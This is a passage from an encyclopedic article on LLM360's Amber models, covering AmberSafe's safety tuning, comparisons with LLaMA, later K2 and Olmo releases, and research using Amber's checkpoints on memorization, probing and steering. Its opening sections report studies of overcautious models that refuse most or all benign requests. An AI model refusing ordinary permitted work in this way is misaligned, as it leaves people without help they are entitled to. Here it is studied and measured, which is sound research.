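Later work on other models suggests that how much usefulness a model loses in safety training depends heavily on the training data and method. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) includes a version of ALLaM, an Arabic language model, trained only on refusals. At three checkpoints it refused all harmful requests, but also at least 99.8% of benign ones. A DPO version refused 84.5% of the harmful requests and 13.0% of the benign ones. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) compares standard DPO with a modified form on an 8-billion-parameter Llama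 3.1. The modified form did at least as well as standard DPO on all six safety measures and scored within a point of it on both measures of usefulness.

### Is AmberSafe safe?

The large TruthfulQA gain is weak evidence about this. A typical question is whether some everyday habit causes a disease, and answering it harms nobody. The model also has no opportunity to refuse in the leaderboard's version, because it doesn't write anything. The testing program just measures the probability the model gives to a list of true and false answers. Many of the true answers deny a popular belief or admit uncertainty, so training on cautious answers may have been enough to raise AmberSafe's score.

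Testing refusal requires giving a model harmful requests and counting how many it fulfils, as *SORRY-Bench* (2024) does. It finds very large differences between models of Amber's period. An early instruction-tuned Mistral 7B fulfilled more than 90% of the requests, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fulfilled 12%.

Refusal of harmless requests needs to be tested separately from compliance with harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured both errors in 21 models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Even if AmberSafe's lower MT-Bench score reflects excessive caution, the model may not reliably refuse harmful requests.

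Neither LLM360's paper nor its model card gives AmberSafe a score on either kind of test, and no independent safety test of the model seems to have been published. The model is named for what LLM360 trained it to be, but how well the training worked is unknown.

### Why Amber trails LLaMA

Amber has the same architecture as LLaMA-7B and nearly the same settings, and it was trained on about a quarter more text. It still scored 4.5 points lower on average, and half of that gap came from ARC.

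Liu and colleagues blame the gaps in Meta's description of LLaMA's data, because they consider cleaning, filtering and the mix of sources crucial. They cite CrystalCoder as evidence, since it was trained on more carefully prepared data and averaged 50.92, above LLaMA's 49.69. But CrystalCoder also differed from Amber in parts of its architecture, its hardware and its order of training. Its lead over LLaMA comes from MMLU, and it scored lower than LLaMA on ARC and HellaSwag.

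The other open reproductions give mixed support. Both versions of OpenLLaMA and RedPajama's base model also scored below LLaMA on ARC, as one would expect if Meta's data contained something that the public copies lacked. But LLM360 followed OpenLLaMA-v2's data recipe apart from adding C4, and Amber still did worse than that model. OpenLLaMA-v2 trained on less text, yet it scored three points higher on average and 10.5 points higher on MMLU. Meta's undisclosed data cannot explain a gap between two models built from nearly the same public sources, so the added C4 text or the faults in Amber's training run may account for part of the shortfall.

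### Later fully documented models

LLM360's next large model was K2 Diamond, with 65 billion parameters. In the K2 paper, Liu and colleagues report that it surpassed LLaMA-65B, and rivalled Llama2-70B with about 35% less computation. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, then for a shorter stage on longer documents, and published 140 checkpoints. They also released checkpoints from two loss spikes, sudden rises in the loss that had forced them to restart from an earlier point, so that others could study the failures.

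For K2 Chat, the team mixed safety examples into the general chat data. The first version was trained on about 2,700 examples from a dataset of questions that a model should decline, along with more than four million other examples. It often gave unsafe answers to adversarial prompts.

The project continued at the Institute of Foundation Models. In January 2026, MBZUAI (2026) announced K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model that it described as open from the pretraining data onward. The European Open Source AI Index lists public links for the model's data, weights and code.

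In September, MBZUAI (2026) launched K2 Horizon, six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026) noted in *K2 Horizon* that the training data was still missing. By November, *K2-Horizon* (2026), the models' technical paper, listed 21.6 terabytes of released data. Four of the models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of which were synthetic (generated or rewritten by software).

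The other main developer of such models is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. In November 2025, it released its flagship family with what *Olmo 3* calls the entire "model flow", including the means to trace results back to the training data. A year later, it released five small models of up to 2.7 billion parameters for studying training. *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a modern counterpart to Pythia, whose largest model scores around chance on MMLU.

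| Model | Date | Parameters (billions) | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | Dec 2023 | 6.7 | 1.26 | 360 |
| K2 Diamond | Jan 2025 (paper) | 65 | 1.4 | 140 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | Sep 2026 | 7 | 22 | 70 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | Sep 2026 | 375 | 15.1 | 68 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | Nov 2026 | 2.7 | 5.07 | 1,707 for all five sizes |

The 7B model in K2 Horizon is close to Amber in size but was trained on 17 times as much text. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to Amber, its pretraining took about 9 × 10²³ operations, 18 times as many as Amber's and more than K2 Diamond's. Its 70 checkpoints include some from later stages of training, so those from pretraining are on average more than 300 billion tokens apart. Amber's are 3.5 billion tokens apart, so Amber, though older and much weaker, is better for finding when a change took place during pretraining.

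## What researchers have learned from Amber's checkpoints and data

### How much text Amber memorized

Language models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word, which is a privacy risk if the text contains personal information. Liu and colleagues measured how often Amber does this, as an example of what others could do with the release. They took 1,000 sequences from each of the 360 data chunks, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and let it generate the next 32. The memorization score is the share of generated tokens that match the training text at the same position:

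score = matching tokens / 32

If 24 of the 32 tokens match, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the model reproduced the passage exactly. The test misses near-copies, because one extra word shifts everything after it out of position.

Amber reproduced more than 1% of the sequences exactly. The full dataset has about 614 million sequences, so 1% would be roughly six million. Scores also clustered at exactly 1, so Liu and colleagues conclude that Amber can often reproduce much more than 32 tokens.

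Liu and colleagues repeated the test at ten checkpoints. Each checkpoint's memorization score was highest for the most recent chunks. The score for a given chunk dropped a little with further training, then rose again. They don't explain the rise, but duplicates in later chunks could have reinforced the memorization, or Amber may have become better at guessing predictable text. Checkpoints also tended to memorize the same sequences, which fits both explanations.

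An exact match does not prove that the model memorized a passage. Amber's data includes a lot of code, and a model can often complete a standard software licence or a numbered list without having seen that particular copy. Liu and colleagues also scored checkpoints on chunks the model had not yet seen, which gives a baseline for such guesses. The 1% figure covers only chunks the model had seen and does not subtract this baseline.

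### What probes found in the checkpoints

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, used all 360 checkpoints to study when a model starts to represent distinctions such as true and false. They prepared five sets of labelled sentences:

| Property | Source | Distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | True and false answers |
| Toxicity | ToxiGen | Toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups |
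| Privacy | ConfAIde, plus examples written by GPT-4 | Statements that do or do not violate privacy |
| Fairness | StereoSet | Stereotyped and other statements |
| Robustness | SST-2 | Normal sentences and copies with some letters switched between upper and lower case |

Qian and colleagues fed each sentence to a checkpoint and recorded each layer's activations at the last token as a list x of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe computes w·x + b and assigns one label if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. They fitted the weights w and the constant b on four fifths of the examples and tested the probe on the rest. They trained a separate probe for each of the 32 layers in each of the 360 checkpoints, or 11,520 probes for each property.

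Probe accuracy rose over the earliest checkpoints and then fluctuated for the rest of pretraining. It was highest in the middle layers, around the 18th. The team found the same pattern in the first 60 checkpoints of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model from Ai2.

High probe accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the distinction, but the model may not use it when it writes. Amber's TruthfulQA score tended to fall during pretraining even though the probes continued to separate true answers from false ones. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this gap between what a model represents and what it produces.

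A probe can also succeed by picking up on superficial cues. The robustness probe only has to detect odd capital letters, which is little evidence of whether the model can cope with them. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of OLMo checkpoints, lists standard checks for this problem, such as testing a probe on paraphrases or on words missing from its training examples. It tests probes on sentence constructions they were not trained on, which it describes as a stricter check, and compares them with a baseline that uses only individual words. Qian and colleagues compare their probes with random guessing, which is right about 50% of the time.

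### Steering AmberChat with an older checkpoint

Qian and colleagues next used the checkpoints to change how AmberChat behaves. To build a steering vector for truthfulness, they averaged a layer's activations over true statements and subtracted the average over false ones. They then added this vector v to AmberChat's activations h at every step of generation:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength. If it is too large, the model produces gibberish, in one example repeating "the cost of the cost". The team therefore limited how much steering could worsen AmberChat's predictions of ordinary text, and searched for the best layer and strength within that limit.

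They took one vector from AmberChat itself and another from ckpt_179, chosen only because it is halfway through pretraining. The table shows how each vector changed AmberChat's scores. Higher scores are better, except for toxic text.

| Measure | AmberChat | With ckpt_179 vector | With AmberChat's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 0.393 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Informative answers | 0.948 | 0.934 | 0.948 |
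| Toxic text | 0.092 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| Privacy | 0.506 | 0.618 | 0.519 |
| Fairness | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.458 |
| Robustness | 0.576 | 0.523 | 0.537 |
| MMLU | 0.366 | 0.336 | 0.339 |

Both vectors made AmberChat much more truthful, at least according to the fine-tuned GPT-3 model that graded the answers. The difference between the two vectors is much less certain, because Qian and colleagues tested on only half of TruthfulQA's 817 questions and give no error range. The earlier checkpoint's lead amounts to about 14 answers. It is safer to conclude that a vector from halfway through pretraining works about as well as one from the finished chat model.

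Fine-tuning on a small set of true answers worked less well. Updating all of AmberChat's weights raised the share of true answers to only 0.423 and cut its MMLU score to 0.236, slightly below random guessing.

Steering AmberChat for truthfulness lowered its fairness and robustness scores, but both started only slightly above 50%, the score expected from random guessing on these two-choice tests. The fairness test also measures whether a model recognizes stereotypes, which is different from avoiding them. A steering vector built for fairness provides better evidence of a trade-off. It raised the fairness score from 0.538 to 0.580 but lowered a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 0.373 to 0.285.

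The team also built a general-purpose vector from 10,000 examples of PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset used to train AmberSafe. The vector improved AmberChat in several of the five areas with little loss of general ability. AmberSafe still did best overall, with a clear lead in privacy and truthfulness. This comparison is a partial outside check on AmberSafe, but it does not measure how often the model refuses harmful requests.

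Steering also worked on OLMo. A vector from one of its pretraining checkpoints raised the tuned model's share of true answers from 0.467 to 0.671.

### Rerunning the start of training

Qian and colleagues also used Amber's code and data to retrain part of the model to test a theory that neural networks learn in two phases. In the first, "fitting", a layer's activations gain information about the input. In the second, "compression", they lose details of the input but keep gaining information about the label, such as whether a statement is true.

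This kind of information is hard to calculate for thousands of numbers at once, so the team used a simpler measure of statistical dependence. In the published checkpoints, dependence on the input only fell. The team suspected that the rise had happened before the first checkpoint, which LLM360 saved after about 3.5 billion tokens.

To check, they trained from random weights on the first data chunk with LLM360's code and settings, but saved checkpoints more often, and the missing rise appeared. A chunk took about 370 GPU-hours on LLM360's cluster, so the rerun needed far less computing power than a full training run.

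If the theory's description is right, Amber's fitting phase took less than 0.3% of pretraining. That chunk falls entirely within the warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising, so the experiment can't distinguish an effect of the warm-up from a general law of learning.

### Does longer pretraining make a model harder to tune?

Developers usually fine-tune the last checkpoint, assuming that more pretraining gives a better starting point. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested this assumption by fine-tuning intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and Amber. They used two instruction datasets and one for answering questions about images. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that worked best on the task being taught.

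The effect was clearest in OLMo-1B. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but its instruction-tuned versions got worse beyond about 2.5 trillion. After tuning on one of the instruction sets, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on ARC than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

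Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. They trained small models for different lengths of time and added random noise of the same size to their weights. The noise did more harm to models that had trained longer, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Longer pretraining therefore improves the base model but also increases the damage from later changes, and at some point the damage can grow faster than the improvement.

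Amber's training probably stopped well before that point. OLMo-1B began to decline at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, whereas Amber was trained on only 188. The 7B OLMo model had been trained on about 400 without declining. Springer and colleagues name only the OLMo models when they summarize where the effect appears, and put Amber's curves in an appendix.

Those curves need careful reading because the checkpoint labels do not match LLM360's numbering. The table compares the token counts in the paper with those implied by 360 equal chunks. The last column gives the learning rate, estimated from Amber's published schedule.

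| Label in the paper | Tokens in the paper (trillions) | Tokens by LLM360's numbering (trillions) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ckpt_040 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ckpt_102 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ckpt_244 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ckpt_306 | 0.94 | 1.07 | 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ckpt_358 | 1.1 | 1.26 | 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ckpt_410 | 1.3 | does not exist | – |

The paper's token counts fit a run with 410 checkpoints, but LLM360's numbering ends at ckpt_359. If Springer and colleagues loaded LLM360's file named ckpt_358, they used an almost finished model. The point labelled ckpt_410 may be the final model. If so, the last two points on Amber's curves represent nearly identical models but are plotted about 0.2 trillion tokens apart.

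### Why a checkpoint is not a finished smaller model

As the table shows, Amber's later checkpoints have seen more text but have also trained at a lower learning rate, which usually improves a model by letting it settle. Comparing the checkpoints therefore cannot separate the effect of more text from that of a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their tests on published checkpoints, and they trained each of their own small models on a complete learning-rate schedule that ended at zero.

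In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured how much an unfinished schedule affects a model's test scores. They trained models on 20 and 40 billion tokens with complete schedules, then compared them with checkpoints saved at the same points in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints scored only 0.3 to 0.4 points lower on general language tests.

The gap grew after all the models received the same fine-tuning. With sixteen attempts at each problem, the finished 40-billion-token model solved 17.96% of the easiest problems in a mathematics test, while the matching intermediate checkpoint solved 9.38%. Qi and colleagues warn against using such checkpoints as stand-ins for fully trained smaller models, and say the study by Springer and colleagues may have this problem.

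Amber's learning rate at ckpt_179 was still more than five times its final value, so this checkpoint is a poor guide to how a model trained on only 630 billion tokens would perform. This objection applies less to the steering result, because Qian and colleagues used ckpt_179 only as a source of vectors, which they applied to AmberChat.

### Comparing Amber with brain scans

*Triple Phase Transitions* (Nakagi, Tada and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models become more similar to the human brain as they learn. The researchers used Amber to check results from two versions of OLMo and the Japanese-English model LLM-jp.

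Six people had watched 8.3 hours of films and television drama in a brain scanner. The researchers gave each model written descriptions of the story and recorded its activations. They fitted a linear formula to predict activity at each point in the brain from those activations, and tested it on scans they had held back. They treated better predictions as closer alignment with the brain. They also tested the models on benchmarks such as MMLU and measured how strongly the correct answers showed up in the activations.

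In the three main models, alignment rose sharply between about 1 and 10 billion training tokens, as the models began to answer in the requested format. Alignment then fell until about 300 billion tokens, while benchmark scores stagnated. After that, the models began to solve the tasks, the correct answers showed up more strongly in their activations, and alignment recovered slightly.

Amber's alignment with the brain also changed in phases, most visibly around layer 22. However, Amber learned to follow the format of the tasks but not to solve them, and the late rise in information about correct answers was slightly weaker than in the other models. This fits its low MMLU score.

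Amber provides only limited evidence for the late phase. Nakagi and colleagues used 18 of its checkpoints, but 15 come from the first quarter of training, so only three fall clearly after 300 billion tokens. For the main models, they also focused on layers where all the changes were visible, which could make the pattern look more regular than it is across the whole model.

### Why researchers often choose other models

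These studies all rely on a single training run of Amber. Without a second run, nobody can tell whether a change at a particular checkpoint would happen again or came from a restart, a skipped chunk or the order of the data. Repeating a test on another model helps, as Qian and colleagues did with OLMo, but the models differ in too many ways for anyone to identify the cause if their results disagree.

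Studies of model size need several models trained in similar ways. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), for example, uses OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 1 billion or more. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates* examines the earliest stage of learning, using 37 checkpoints from the first 76 billion tokens of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 run, including the untrained model. Amber has about 21 checkpoints over the same number of tokens and none from before training.

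Amber's closely spaced checkpoints are no longer a clear advantage either. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), OLMo-3-7B has checkpoints about every 4 billion tokens, nearly as close as Amber's 3.5 billion, over a training run of about 6 trillion tokens. The study also uses Apertus-8B, whose checkpoints are about 210 billion tokens apart but extend to 15 trillion. Researchers who want both closely spaced checkpoints and a stronger model now have good reason to choose OLMo-3.

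Amber's simple training plan can still be useful because LLM360 used one shuffled mix of data throughout, so a change in the model's behaviour is unlikely to come from a planned change in the training data. By contrast, *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) leaves the later stages of Apertus's training out of its pretraining curve because they change several conditions at once.

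*ULPack* (October 2026), a study of how to compress series of checkpoints without losing information, needs only the models' weights. It uses part of Amber's ckpt_100 and ckpt_101, alongside files from BLOOM, Pythia and MultiBERTs. The Amber part contains 82 blocks of weights and takes up 3.50 gigabytes. That matches eight of Amber's 32 layers plus its output table at two bytes per weight, which suggests that LLM360 published these checkpoints in a 16-bit format. If so, the caution about rounding in early checkpoints may apply to them too.
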